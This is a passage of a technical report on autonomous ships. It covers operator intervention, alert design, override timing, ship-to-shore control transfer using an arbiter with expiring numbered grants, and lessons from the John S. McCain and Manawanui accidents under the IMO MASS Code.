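An officer who always intervened would have a perfect sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0. One of the seven came close, intervening in seven of the eight scenarios, while another intervened in only two. Results also varied widely between scenarios. In one, all seven officers correctly intervened. In another, five intervened although the plan was sound, and two of those steered into a close-quarters situation without realising it. They told the researchers afterwards that they thought they had handled it well.

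The officers who felt that they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. This is a problem for any ROC that relies on operators to judge when they understand enough to intervene. The experiment was small and most of its scenarios were difficult. The officers had also never worked with the system before, so practice might improve the results.

The equal mix of good and bad plans also makes unnecessary interventions look less important than they would be in service. If a better system proposed a bad manoeuvre in 10 of 1,000 alerts, an operator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 would correct eight of the ten bad plans but also interrupt 198 of the 990 good ones. That is about 25 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. If even a few of those unnecessary interventions create new dangers, the operator could do more harm than good. Improving the automation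 makes the ratio worse unless the operator's specificity also improves.

Several officers who intervened unnecessarily said they had only wanted the manoeuvre to start sooner. A button to start the proposed manoeuvre immediately might prevent some of these interventions, because officers would not have to take over the steering.

### What an alert should contain

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing down the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Porathe recounts that between five and nine in the morning, the ship's diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm close to land, the generators began to shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the ship lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before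 the engineers restored power.

Porathe wrote before investigators published their final report and calls the account a probable scenario. The case still illustrates the weakness of an alarm that indicates a fault but not its possible consequences. A low-oil alarm that clears by itself looks like a minor matter for the engineers. If the alarm had also warned that the engines might stop in heavy seas, the officers on the bridge might have treated it as a reason to stay in sheltered water. Porathe also suggests letting the crew defer the shutdown, since a damaged engine may be better than a grounded ship.

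Paragraph II/13.3 of IMO's Code addresses the first point, providing that an alert should make the consequences clear and help the operator choose an action. The paragraph follows the principles of IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which ranks alerts by priority. The alert system should be able to keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority alerts. An audible alert should lead the operator to the station that controls the function concerned, where the operator can call up the cause and information to support a decision.

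Under the Code, only the station of the operator in charge should present an alert for acknowledgement or silencing. Other stations may display the alert for information and should show what the operator in charge has done about it. This reduces the risk that one person silences an alert that another needed to hear. The master should receive alerts at all times.

In a handover, the timing of an alert matters as much as its content. Paragraph II/13.4.1 says an alert should be raised in situations such as when a critical system "is about to exceed" its operational design domain. This gives the operator some time while the automation still works. If the alert comes only after the limit has passed, the handover begins when the automation may no longer be reliable.

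Porathe's proposal for a "quickly getting into the loop" display puts these ideas on one screen. In the example, another ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way. The display contains:

- an icon showing the type of encounter and the other ship's position as seen from the bridge
- an orange border, meaning that this is a warning and the operator does not have to act
- a shrinking red pie chart showing the time left before the ship manoeuvres by itself
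- the weather, visibility and daylight, which affect the rules that apply
- the automation's analysis and planned action
- other possible actions that the operator can choose with a click.

The countdown would give the operator the information that the masters in the survey seem to have lacked before they reached the bridge. The choice of actions would also have suited the officers in the simulator who agreed with a manoeuvre but wanted it made sooner.

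Porathe acknowledges a serious weakness in the proposal. The automation can select the right information only if it has analysed the situation correctly, but a handover may be necessary because it has not. A clear display of a wrong analysis could mislead an operator more than a screen full of raw data. The operator therefore needs the camera picture or the radar echoes beside the automation's interpretation.

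### A live trial in a harbour

Christensen and colleagues tested a system that chooses a cautious short manoeuvre for the time between the alert and the operator's response. It makes this choice with a vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and describes them in words. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works mainly with positions and movements, so it can steer around a buoy but would not interpret the flag on it as a sign that divers are in the water.

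In five runs with a small vessel in a harbour, the researchers triggered an alert by hand near a diving flag. A model chose one of several paths that the software had already checked for water and obstacles, and the vessel began to follow it. The operator ashore saw the chosen path and a short explanation, then took control with a joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. The full sequence worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to respond, during which a vessel at 10 knots covers about 150 metres. In separate tests on still images, models that answered in under 10 seconds were almost as good at scene understanding, so the delay came largely from the choice of model.

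The researchers also compared the system with simple rules on 40 harbour scenes. A human panel found its chosen path acceptable in 68% of them, compared with 45% for staying in place and 50% for keeping to starboard. With so few scenes, the margins of error overlap. A 68% acceptance rate is also modest for a manoeuvre the vessel carries out without prior approval, although the operator can stop it at any moment.

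The operators' requests are the more useful result of the trial. They wanted the display to show at all times who or what was in control. They disliked looking back and forth between the map and the camera picture, and wanted the hazard, its distance and the planned path drawn on the picture. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard, and preferred short phrases to dense text. The explanation in one run was about 50 words long, which would take about 12 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, more than half of the shorter time window in Veitch's experiment.

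These comments come from a single scenario in which the researchers triggered the alert themselves, so the trial did not test whether the system could detect a hazard and start a handover on its own.

### Showing intentions without overloading the operator

Designers use the word "transparency" for how well an operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares reviewed 100 studies of transparency published between 2015 and March 2025 and found that unsafe actions by operators, such as intervening too late, were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An operator who sees the ship's planned actions only when an alert sounds has to learn how to read them while responding to the alert.

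The review recommends showing risk directly on the chart, including how close another ship will come and when, and displaying which collision rule the system is applying. This would help with the kind of decision that the officers in the simulator found difficult. If the display shows that the system is treating the other ship as the one that must give way, the operator can check whether that ship is turning. With only the planned route on the chart, the operator has to guess the reasoning behind it.

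Every explanation on the screen takes time to read, and an operator under pressure may concentrate on it and stop watching the traffic. The review therefore proposes adaptive transparency, in which software estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. An overloaded operator might see only the recommended action, while one with time to spare would also see the reasons and alternatives.

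This proposal still needs testing. It depends on estimates of workload that are not yet reliable, and if an estimate is wrong, the system could hide a fact that would have revealed its mistake. A simpler arrangement would always show the same short summary first and let the operator open the details. The operator in the six-minute example might see "Ship ahead, 1.8 miles, closing. Turning to starboard in 2 minutes. Depth clear." This takes a few seconds to read. The reasoning and the other options could be one click away, always in the same place.

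Some of the information can be conveyed without text. For example, an operator can tell where to look faster from a sound on the left than from a sentence. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes an NTNU workstation with a panoramic view, sound that comes from the direction of its source, and other sensory feedback. It reports that these features improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. The organisation promotes autonomous technology, so independent trials with working operators would be better evidence.

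### Ample time and an immediate override

Under paragraph II/8.7.4 of IMO's Code, an operator taking over must have "ample time" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Paragraph III/16.5 calls for a simple, immediate and independent override at any location where people can control navigation.

The override shortens only the ten seconds that the time budget allows for acting, not the 90 seconds for understanding the situation and deciding. The fastest intervention in the Norwegian simulator came 15 seconds after the alert, and an instant override makes it easier to act before understanding the situation. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren says that meaningful control is "not just a symbolic emergency button"; it also takes authority, awareness and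 time.

The operator must still be able to override the system at once, for example if it is steering towards a ferry. But the first response could be limited, for example to slowing down, if that is safe, while the operator works out what to do next. Porathe doubts that operators who have long been out of practice can steer a ship fully by hand, and suggests that they set a heading and speed or move points on the planned route instead. A joystick would remain for emergencies. The display should also confirm that the override has taken effect, because an operator who is wrong about whether the automation is still steering may make the situation worse.

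An override that works independently of the navigation system is harder to provide ashore than on board. On the bridge, a separate switch can disconnect the system even if its software has frozen. A command from a ROC has to cross the data link, so if the link is down, the operator cannot intervene and the ship must be able to respond safely on its own.

The Code does not specify a figure for "ample". Porathe asks whether operators need something closer to six seconds or six minutes, and concludes that it depends on how complex the situation is and how far the operator's attention has drifted from it. Porathe proposes giving operators a readiness level that corresponds to a maximum response time. An operator following one ship through a narrow channel might have to respond within seconds, while one looking after several ships in the open ocean might have minutes. The current level would determine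 how early the automation raises an alert, and the automation should never abandon the ship to an unprepared operator.

For this to work, the level has to match what operators can do. An owner could measure that with unannounced drills on ordinary watches, including the last hour of the night, and record when the operator reached the station, understood the situation and gave a correct command. The time budget should use the slowest credible result, not the average. If the budget comes out negative for a stretch of coast, the owner can improve the sensors, slow the ship down or put the operator in continuous control there. Slowing down is the cheapest to try. If the owner's ship in the example slowed from 10 knots to 7, the two ships would close at 17 knots, and the operator would have about one more minute before they met.

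## Transfer of control between ship and shore with one active controller

An owner may want an operator ashore to steer along the open coast and officers on the bridge to steer in harbour. This requires a control transfer, which moves the technical ability to command the ship from one control station to another. It is separate from a command transfer, in which one person takes over responsibility from another. During a control transfer, the rudder and engine must respond to only one station at a time, and the people at both stations must know which one has control.

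### Five conditions for a safe transfer

Paragraph III/18.2.5 of IMO's Code sets five conditions for a safe transfer:

- The control stations, the ROCs and the ship can exchange and synchronise all the necessary information.
- Operators can transfer control safely and securely even during a failure, a recovery or an emergency at the ROC or control station.
- Nobody can exercise control from several locations at the same time.
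- The ROC and the ship both clearly show where control currently lies.
- The transfer causes no loss of control of the ship.

These conditions are hard to meet together when the data link is poor. If a ROC goes silent and a backup ROC has to take over, the backup's operators cannot tell from the silence whether the first ROC has lost its power or only one of its links. If it has lost only a link, its operators may still reach the ship by another route, and both stations could then send commands. The condition on displays is also hard to meet exactly, because a screen ashore can only show which controller was active when the last message left the ship.

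The Code does not specify how long an interruption must last to count as a loss of control, or which station may take control from another. The immediate override in paragraph III/16.5 partly answers the second question, because someone on the bridge who overrides a ROC in effect takes control without the ROC's consent. The override must therefore also block the ROC's commands, or the ship will have two controllers.

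### The older rule for the bridge and the engine room

Ships have faced this problem on a smaller scale since officers gained direct control of the engine from the bridge. Regulation II-1/31 of SOLAS allows remote control of the propulsion machinery from only one location at a time, and each location must have an indicator showing which one is in control. Control can be transferred between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the main machinery space or its control room, so an officer on the bridge cannot take control from an engineer who is working on the engine. The system must also prevent the thrust from changing significantly during the transfer, and engineers must be able to control the machinery locally if any part of the remote system fails.

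Under DNV's class rules for control systems on ordinary ships, a station normally receives control only when someone there acknowledges the transfer, and an audible warning sounds before the transfer. The rules make an exception for stations so close together that the people at them can see and hear each other. The main station can take control without acknowledgement.

SOLAS specifies who may complete a transfer, and DNV's rules specify who must agree to it. The MASS Code leaves both decisions to the owner and the flag state. This is understandable, because the right answer depends on whether anyone is on board. A rule like the one in SOLAS, which lets only people close to the machinery release control, would prevent a backup ROC from taking over a ship with no crew. On a crewed ship, the same rule would stop someone ashore from taking the rudder from the officers during a manoeuvre.

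Both older rules also assume that a cable connects stations in the same hull. A congested satellite link can deliver an order half a minute late, whereas a cable can break but does not usually cause such a delay.

### A transfer step by step

Engineers often specify a procedure like this as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The design below is one possible design for the small container ship described earlier. It centres on an arbiter, a small onboard computer that passes commands from one station to the rudder and engine and blocks commands from all others. The ship has left harbour, and the officer on the bridge is about to pass control to the ROC.

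| Step | What happens | Bridge display | ROC display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The ROC asks for steering and engine control | "ROC requests steering and engine" | "Bridge has control. Request sent" |
| Readiness checks | Software compares data and tests the link | Checks passed and failed | Checks passed and failed |
| Matching | The ROC's controls line up with the current orders | Current orders | Current orders beside the ROC's settings |
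| Acceptance | The officer agrees, then the operator accepts | "Waiting for ROC to accept" | "Accept steering and engine?" |
| Switch | The arbiter blocks the bridge and admits the ROC | "ROC has control. Stay at the controls" | "Waiting for the ship" |
| Confirmation | The ship's reply reaches the ROC, which answers it | "ROC has control and has answered" | "You have control" |
| Release | The officer leaves the controls | "ROC has control" | "You have control. Bridge released" |

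The request should name each function being transferred. Different stations can control steering and propulsion, and an operator who receives control of only one function may assume they control both.

The readiness checks cover the ship, the link and the receiving station. The software might check that both ends have the same voyage plan and list of active alerts, that the link is fast enough for manual steering, and that the operator who has logged in is qualified for this ship. Even if all these checks succeed, the operator may still lack information that the officer has to share in conversation, such as a passing arrangement the officer has just agreed by radio.

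Matching the ROC's controls to the ship's settings before the switch prevents a sudden change of course or speed. Suppose the officer is holding the rudder at 3 degrees to starboard against a crosswind, with the engine at 60%. If the ROC's controls are at zero, the rudder will centre and the engine will slow as soon as the arbiter switches. The ROC's levers could follow the ship's settings automatically before the switch, or the operator could line them up by hand. The autopilot mode and its set heading have to match as well.

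The switch should be a single change in the arbiter's record, so that exactly one station can command the ship at any moment. The operator can then order a small change of heading and check that the rudder responds. The officer stays at the controls until the ROC has answered, so that someone can act at once if the transfer fails.

Any failed check, refusal or long silence before the switch cancels the transfer and leaves control with the bridge. The operator ashore can refuse because the traffic is too complicated to take on, and the officer because a manoeuvre is under way. Refusing should be as easy as accepting, because otherwise a busy person may accept just to clear the message.

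On a ship with people on board, the Code also places the master on board, so it makes sense to let the bridge take control from the ROC at any time without the ROC's consent. The ROC should not normally be able to take control from an attended bridge, but it could be allowed to if nobody there responds to repeated alarms, since the officer may have collapsed. On a ship without a crew, the backup ROC needs a similar right to take control from the main one, and the owner has to rank the stations in advance so that they do not keep taking control from each other.

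### Why both ends can never be certain

The confirmation step has a weakness that better software cannot remove, known as the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn and waits for a reply, to avoid attacking alone. The second sends a reply but cannot tell whether it arrived, so he waits for confirmation too. Each new messenger leaves the general who sent it with the same doubt.

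A short proof shows that no number of messengers is enough. Suppose some plans with a limited number of messages always work, and take one with the fewest. The enemy may capture the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger hears nothing more either way, so must act the same whether or not the messenger arrives. Because the plan always works, the other general must also act the same in both cases. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and still have a working plan, which contradicts the assumption that the plan had the fewest messages. A plan with no messages cannot work either, because the second general would not know when to attack.

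If a ship and a ROC each had to be certain that the other agreed before acting, a lost message could leave both waiting. When the ROC's acceptance of control goes unanswered, its operator cannot tell whether the acceptance or the ship's reply was lost. The bridge still has control if the acceptance was lost, but the ROC has it if only the reply was lost. Resending the acceptance usually settles the matter within seconds, but not while the link is down.

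The proof still allows designers to guarantee that two stations never control the ship at once, if they accept that the ship will sometimes have no active controller for a short time. In open water, this is usually the safer choice, because a ship that holds its course for a few seconds is in less danger than one whose two controllers are trying to turn it in opposite directions.

### Keeping the only record on the ship

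Systems with one active controller usually decide who holds control at one end, rather than requiring ship and shore to agree. An arbiter on the ship makes this decision. Because the rudder and engine are also on board, it can control which commands reach them without confirmation from shore. The arbiter keeps the only valid record of who holds control, and the displays ashore show copies that may be out of date.

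Each time control changes hands, the arbiter issues a new grant with a number one higher than the last. A grant to a ROC lasts only a short time unless the ROC renews it. The arbiter accepts a command only if:

- it comes from the station that holds control
- it bears the number of the current grant
- the grant has not expired.

Because a grant of control expires, control can move when a ROC fails without warning. The arbiter waits for the grant to run out and then, without needing information from shore, gives control to the bridge, a backup ROC or the autonomous navigation system. What the ship should do if none of them can take control is a separate problem.

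The operator ashore should stop relying on a grant slightly before it expires on the ship. This is possible even if the clocks on the ship and ashore show different times. Suppose a grant lasts for a period L. The ROC sends a renewal at time s, and the ship receives it at a later time r. The ROC treats the grant as valid until s + L, while the arbiter treats it as valid until r + L. Since r is later than s, the grant always ends at the ROC first. The two clocks only have to run at nearly the same speed. An error of one part in 10,000 is a thousandth of a second over ten seconds, which a small safety margin would cover.

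The length of the grant is a compromise. If it is too short, a brief interruption takes control away from a healthy ROC. If it is too long, the ship may continue for some time before anyone else can take control from a ROC that has failed. In the worst case, the ROC fails just after renewing its grant. The next controller then has to respond in what remains of the response deadline (TDL):

L + TMR < TDL,

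where TMR is the next controller's maximum response time. If the ship is safe for 60 seconds and the officer on the bridge needs 40, the grant must last less than 20 seconds. At 10 knots, the ship covers about 100 metres in that time.

The MASS Code states what a transfer must achieve but does not include any of these techniques for building it. They are standard in distributed computing, which deals with machines working together over unreliable networks. Databases use them to ensure that only one computer can change a file at a time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described expiring grants, which they called leases, in 1989. An owner could meet the five conditions in another way, but would still have to show the flag state what happens when messages arrive late or not at all.

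A fault in the arbiter could block every station. A second arbiter would help only if the two could never disagree about who had control, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A common solution is to use three arbiters and follow the majority. People on board also need a way to steer that bypasses the arbiters, and the displays should show when someone is using this bypass.

The numbers do not protect the ship from attackers either, because anyone who knows that the current grant is number 42 can guess that the next will be 43. The Code separately calls for the connection to protect data integrity and ensure that data come from authorised, authenticated sources.

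### A lost reply and a late order

The table below shows one transfer and what happens after it. Messages normally take half a second in each direction, grants last ten seconds, and the ROC renews its grant every two seconds. All the figures are invented.

| Time | At the ROC | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The operator accepts control, and the station sends the acceptance | The bridge has control under grant 41 |
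| 0.5 s | The screen shows "Waiting for the ship" | The arbiter gives the ROC grant 42, valid until 10.5 s. Its reply never arrives |
| 2.0 s | The station sends the same acceptance again | The ROC has control |
| 2.5 s | The screen still shows "Waiting for the ship" | The arbiter recognises the repeat, keeps the number 42, extends the grant to 12.5 s and replies again |
| 3.0 s | The reply arrives, and the screen shows "You have control". The station answers with number 42 | The bridge display still tells the officer to stay |
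| 3.5 s | The operator tests the steering | The answer arrives, and the officer may leave the controls |
| 60 s | The operator orders a turn to port. The order gets stuck on the satellite link, but renewals continue over the mobile network | The ROC has control |
| 61 s | The screen still shows "You have control" | The master sees a small boat to port and takes control. The bridge now holds grant 43 |
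| 61.5 s | The screen shows "Bridge has control" | The master steers clear of the boat |
| 90 s | The operator has control again after a new transfer | The ROC holds grant 44 |
| 95 s | The screen shows "Old order rejected" shortly afterwards | The order to turn to port arrives with number 42, and the arbiter rejects it |

The lost reply leaves the ship without an active controller for two and a half seconds. Only the ROC can command it in the ordinary way, but its operator does not yet know this. The ship keeps its heading and speed, covering about 13 metres at 10 knots. The officer is still at the controls and can take control back immediately. If no further acceptance had reached the ship, grant 42 would have expired at 10.5 seconds and control would have returned to the bridge under a new number.

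The grants need numbers so that the arbiter can detect late orders. At 95 seconds, the ROC holds control and its grant is valid, so an arbiter that checked only the sender and the expiry time would have accepted the late order and turned the ship to port. The order's grant number shows that the operator gave it under an earlier grant, before the master intervened.

Checking the grant number does not block an old order that arrives while the same grant is still current. If the master had not intervened, grant 42 would still have been current at 95 seconds and the ship would have turned 35 seconds late. Each order therefore also needs a time limit, perhaps a second or two for the rudder and longer for a new waypoint.

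### When two stations have control, or none

A transfer can fail by leaving the ship with two controllers, with none, or with people who are wrong about who has control. Designers have better technical defences against having two controllers than against the other two failures. The risk of having two controllers is greatest where an owner has provided backup stations, because each one could also issue commands.

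Backup stations are still worth having. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned SAFEMASS, a study by DNV GL (now DNV) of the risks of autonomous ships. In its second part, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) considered three identical crewless ships supervised from shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator. They recommended a backup workstation in a different place, or a portable device for essential control, so that a single failure would not leave the whole fleet unsupervised. They also called for strict procedures on how many ships operators may steer manually at once. With three ships, a transfer display must show which ship is being transferred as well as which station has control, since an operator could otherwise take control of the wrong ship.

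A ship can be left without a controller when a faulty station prevents the others from taking over. Insurance Journal (2025) reports a collision in which a switch in a steering lever on the bridge wing (the platform at the side of the bridge) probably failed. The chief officer repeatedly pressed the button that should have restored primary steering, without success. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but too late to turn the ship far enough. Investigators found that the delay in starting the emergency procedure contributed to the collision.

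The override had worked, but the crew lost a minute because they kept trying the normal method. A ROC could avoid this delay by showing the override prominently as soon as one ordinary request fails. On a crewless ship, the arbiter should also be able to cut off a station that holds control but is sending nothing usable.

The third type of failure can occur even when the equipment works as designed. The two accidents below involved conventional naval ships with full crews, but they are relevant because crew members had working controls within reach and did not know which ones the ship was responding to.

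### The collision of the John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the busy Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

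The McCain's commanding officer had decided to split the helmsman's work between two people so that neither would be overwhelmed. The helmsman would keep the steering, and a second sailor at the lee helm, the station beside the helm, would control the engines. According to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*, the crew meant to transfer only the engine controls. At 05:20:39, the steering also moved to the lee helm. The rudders went from 3 degrees starboard to amidships, and the ship began to turn to port.

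The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although steering was available throughout at the next station. The commanding officer then ordered the ship to slow down. The crew had not linked the two engine throttles, so the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port engine. It fell to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard engine stayed at 87, which made the ship turn faster.

The Diplomat (2017) reports that as the crew tried to recover, they transferred steering control five times in about two minutes between the helm, the lee helm and an emergency station at the stern. While the stern station had control, the rudders swung briefly to port, towards the tanker. The crew turned them to starboard less than a minute before the collision.

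According to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, steering control probably moved through a "unilateral transfer" made from the lee helm. The steering was in a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard. In this mode, according to the Navy's report as quoted by TapRooT, a company that sells accident investigation methods, the offer of control existed at the other stations. The sailor at the lee helm could therefore take the steering without the helmsman agreeing or even noticing.

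Several of the steps described above would have given the crew a chance to stop this. A request naming the functions would have shown that steering was about to move along with the engines, and the helmsman could have refused. Matching would have kept the rudders at 3 degrees to starboard. A confirmation at both stations would have shown the helmsman why the wheel had stopped working. If the order to turn to port was already set at the stern station before the transfer, a matching check would have revealed it, and the crew might have avoided the swing to port.

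This accident makes DNV's exception for neighbouring stations look weak. The class rules did not apply to the destroyer, but the two sailors sat side by side and could see and hear each other, and still neither noticed the transfer. DNV's rules also concentrate on consent at the station that receives control, whereas on the *John S. McCain* the person who lost control had not consented.

Grant numbers and expiry times would not have prevented the accident. The stations were on the same ship, and the control system correctly recorded which one had the steering, but the crew did not use that record. Pressing a large red override button would have returned the steering to the helm, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have avoided the collision. Nobody pressed it because the crew thought it sent control to the stern.

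The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It said that the touchscreen design had made errors more likely, but did not put the main blame on the controls. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The crew were also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the sailor at the lee helm had not slept at all that night. A better transfer system might have prevented the accident, but so might a rested crew who had practised transfers on the existing system.

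The investigators also criticised the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships. This matters for MASS because the harbour entrance, the obvious place to move control from the ROC to the bridge, is also where traffic is heaviest. It would be better to finish the transfer several miles earlier, while there is still time to deal with a mistake.

The destroyer's crew also failed to warn nearby ships by radio that they thought they had lost steering. *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, Singapore, 2018) reports that the tanker's bridge team presumed the destroyer would pass safely ahead. The ships collided within three minutes of the destroyer's turn. An operator who is unsure who has control of a ship should therefore warn nearby ships before looking for the cause.

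### The Manawanui and mode confusion

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people on board, ran aground on 5 October 2024 while surveying a reef in Samoa. It sank the next day. According to NZDF's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the interim inquiry found that the crew had not disengaged the autopilot when they should have. When the ship did not respond to their attempts to change direction, they concluded that its thruster controls had failed.

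gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* reports that the crew's controls had no effect because the autopilot was engaged, not because the thrusters had failed. Standard procedure should have prompted the crew to check whether the ship was under manual control, but nobody did. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* reports that they regained control at 6.27 pm, when they disengaged the autopilot. By then the ship had grounded several times.

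Control had moved without the helmsman's knowledge on the *John S. McCain*, while the crew of the *Manawanui* thought they had control when it had not been transferred to them. Both crews mistook the ship's lack of response for a breakdown and spent their remaining time on a fault that did not exist. An unresponsive control gives little indication of whether it is broken or lacks authority.

When someone uses a control that lacks authority, the system should show why nothing is happening. For example, if someone moves a thruster lever while the autopilot is engaged, a display beside the lever could show "Autopilot has control" and a button to take over. An arbiter can do the same for a ROC by returning each rejected command with the reason. This would probably help more than another indicator light, because people look at the control they are trying to use.

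The final inquiry, summarised in NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), identified 12 further factors, including training, supervision and haste. The head of the navy also said its ships have too little in common, so people must adapt to new procedures whenever they change ships. An operator in a ROC could have to do this several times in one watch. If moving a lever disengages the autopilot on one ship but not on another, the operator will sooner or later confuse the two. An owner should make transfers work the same way on every ship a ROC operates, even if their equipment differs.

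Aviation researchers call this kind of mistake mode confusion. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), the first part of SAFEMASS, defines it as believing that a system is in a mode it is not in and responding inappropriately as a result. The study distinguishes this from distrust, in which the operator knows what the automation is doing but does not think it will succeed. Better information about the automation's reasoning may reduce distrust, but addressing mode confusion first requires a clear display of who or what has control.

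Øie and colleagues studied highly automated ships with a crew on board, a bridge that could be empty for long periods and no control from shore. They found mode confusion and distrust to be among the most critical hazards in last-minute collision avoidance. The ship normally has two defences left at that stage. The automation tries to reach a safe state, and the operator can step in if it fails. One mistaken belief can defeat both defences, although they look independent in a risk assessment. An operator who wrongly overrides working automation removes the first defence and, by making the wrong manoeuvre, the second as well.

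This finding comes from a two-day workshop with industry experts and from fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. It shows how such a collision could happen but not how often. The two naval accidents make the mechanism more credible, although neither crew overrode automation that was avoiding danger. The *Manawanui*'s autopilot instead held a course towards land, and the crew failed to override it.

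Øie (2020) recommends that operators who are unsure about the automation be able to order the ship into a minimum risk condition, which the Code calls a fallback state. They would not first have to work out which mode the ship is in. On the *Manawanui*, a single button that stopped the ship in any mode might have helped if someone had pressed it in time.

The button would have to work even from a station without control, since a confused operator may well be sitting at one. This weakens the rule of one active controller, because someone ashore could stop a ship while the master was steering it through traffic. A reasonable compromise would let any authorised station request the fallback state and give the person in control a few seconds to cancel the request. If the bridge is empty or nobody responds, the arbiter would carry it out.

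## Handing over the watch and the master's command

On an ordinary ship, the helmsman holds the wheel, the officer of the watch is responsible for navigating safely, and the master commands the ship, even while asleep. Someone can therefore steer the ship without being responsible for it. This causes little trouble on a bridge because these people can see and hear each other. When one of them is ashore, one person can end up with control and another with responsibility without anyone noticing.

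Suppose the officer on the small container ship is passing the night watch to the ROC. At 22:00 the arbiter gives the ROC the steering. The technical switch works, because exactly one station has control. But the remote operator takes it for a test of the controls and goes on reading the traffic notes, expecting the officer to say when the watch begins. The officer sees "ROC has control", assumes the operator now has the watch, and goes to write up the log. At 22:03 a fishing boat turns towards the ship. The operator could steer clear of it but is not looking out, and the officer, who is still responsible, has left the bridge controls.

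Transferring responsibility only after briefing the operator and then moving the controls can reduce this risk. The officer briefly answers for a ship that someone else is steering, but knows the traffic and can take control back at once. If responsibility moved before the controls, the operator would answer for a ship that they could not yet steer. A spoken exchange ("You have the watch", "I have the watch") would complete the command transfer, and both people would log the time.

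The main international rules on watches are in the convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) and its code. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), published by Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, reproduces the relevant text. Under these rules, the officer on watch remains responsible even when the master is on the bridge, until the master specifically says that they have taken over and "this is mutually understood". In the example, neither had said this, so the officer still had the watch.

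### One master at a time

Under IMO's Code, every MASS should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation. Paragraphs II/14.2.1.10 to 15 set out how this works:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times.
- The master may be on board or at a ROC.
- If crew or other persons are on board, the master should be there too.
- Several masters may be responsible during one voyage, but only one at any given time.
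- When command passes to a ROC, within one or between two, the incoming master should first have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the ROC.

The last rule became stronger during drafting. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft prepared with other governments and seafarers' organisations, would have required only that the incoming master be familiar with the ship and the ROC. A master who knows the ship thoroughly may still be unaware of current traffic, such as a ferry crossing ahead.

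The rule does not mention command passing from a ROC to a master on board. This would happen on a ship like MUNIN's, which takes on a crew before arrival. Since the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, the new master would have to take command on boarding, before reaching the bridge. The "ample time" provision in paragraph II/8.7.4 still applies, so the owner could brief the new master during the boat trip out to the ship.

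Read literally, "persons on board" also covers a single technician or a harbour pilot. It also covers people a crewless ship has rescued from the water, when no master can be on board. Flag states will have to decide how to read the rule in these cases.

Moving command ashore also changes how long a master stays in command. A master on board usually serves for weeks or months and sleeps on the ship, whereas a master ashore goes home. The Code places the master on board or at a ROC, so being on call at home does not seem to be enough, and command would have to change with the shift. With 12-hour shifts, a ten-day crossing would have about 20 changes of master. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a concern that such frequent changes could make it hard for masters to exercise their authority, although they are common on ferries.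 The comparison with ferries is only partly reassuring, because a ferry master usually takes over at the berth, on a familiar route, but a master ashore may take over in mid-ocean with a voyage plan that someone else approved.

The Code does not limit how many ships one master may command, though it does limit the number of masters per ship. The joint working group had supported one master for several ships in principle at an earlier session, and Germany proposed in its draft that the conditions be left to the experience-building phase. Until then, the decision rests with the flag states that approve a ROC's master plan.

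### Shared watches and emergencies

Paragraph II/14.3 allows people on board and ashore to share a watch if the lines of authority and responsibility between them are clear. For example, a sailor on the bridge might keep the look-out and report a light to the remote operator, who has charge of the watch and decides what to do. If the link fails, the sailor has nobody to report to, so the master's standing orders have to specify who on board then takes the watch and who wakes them.

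STCW complicates this arrangement by placing the officer in charge of a navigational watch on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom. Paragraph II/14.1.3 of the Code lets a flag state treat a ROC as such a location. This departs from IMO's earlier position, reported in MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023), that STCW did not apply to masters and operators in a ROC. According to IMO's report of the May 2026 session, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of ROCs to make this decision, but the working group kept the paragraph.

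The objection is reasonable. STCW lets an officer visit a separate chartroom only for short periods, when essential, and after making sure the look-out continues. These visits are acceptable because the bridge is a few steps away, which is not true of a ROC. However, treating the ROC as part of the bridge is useful because it means that an operator, like an officer, may not leave until relieved.

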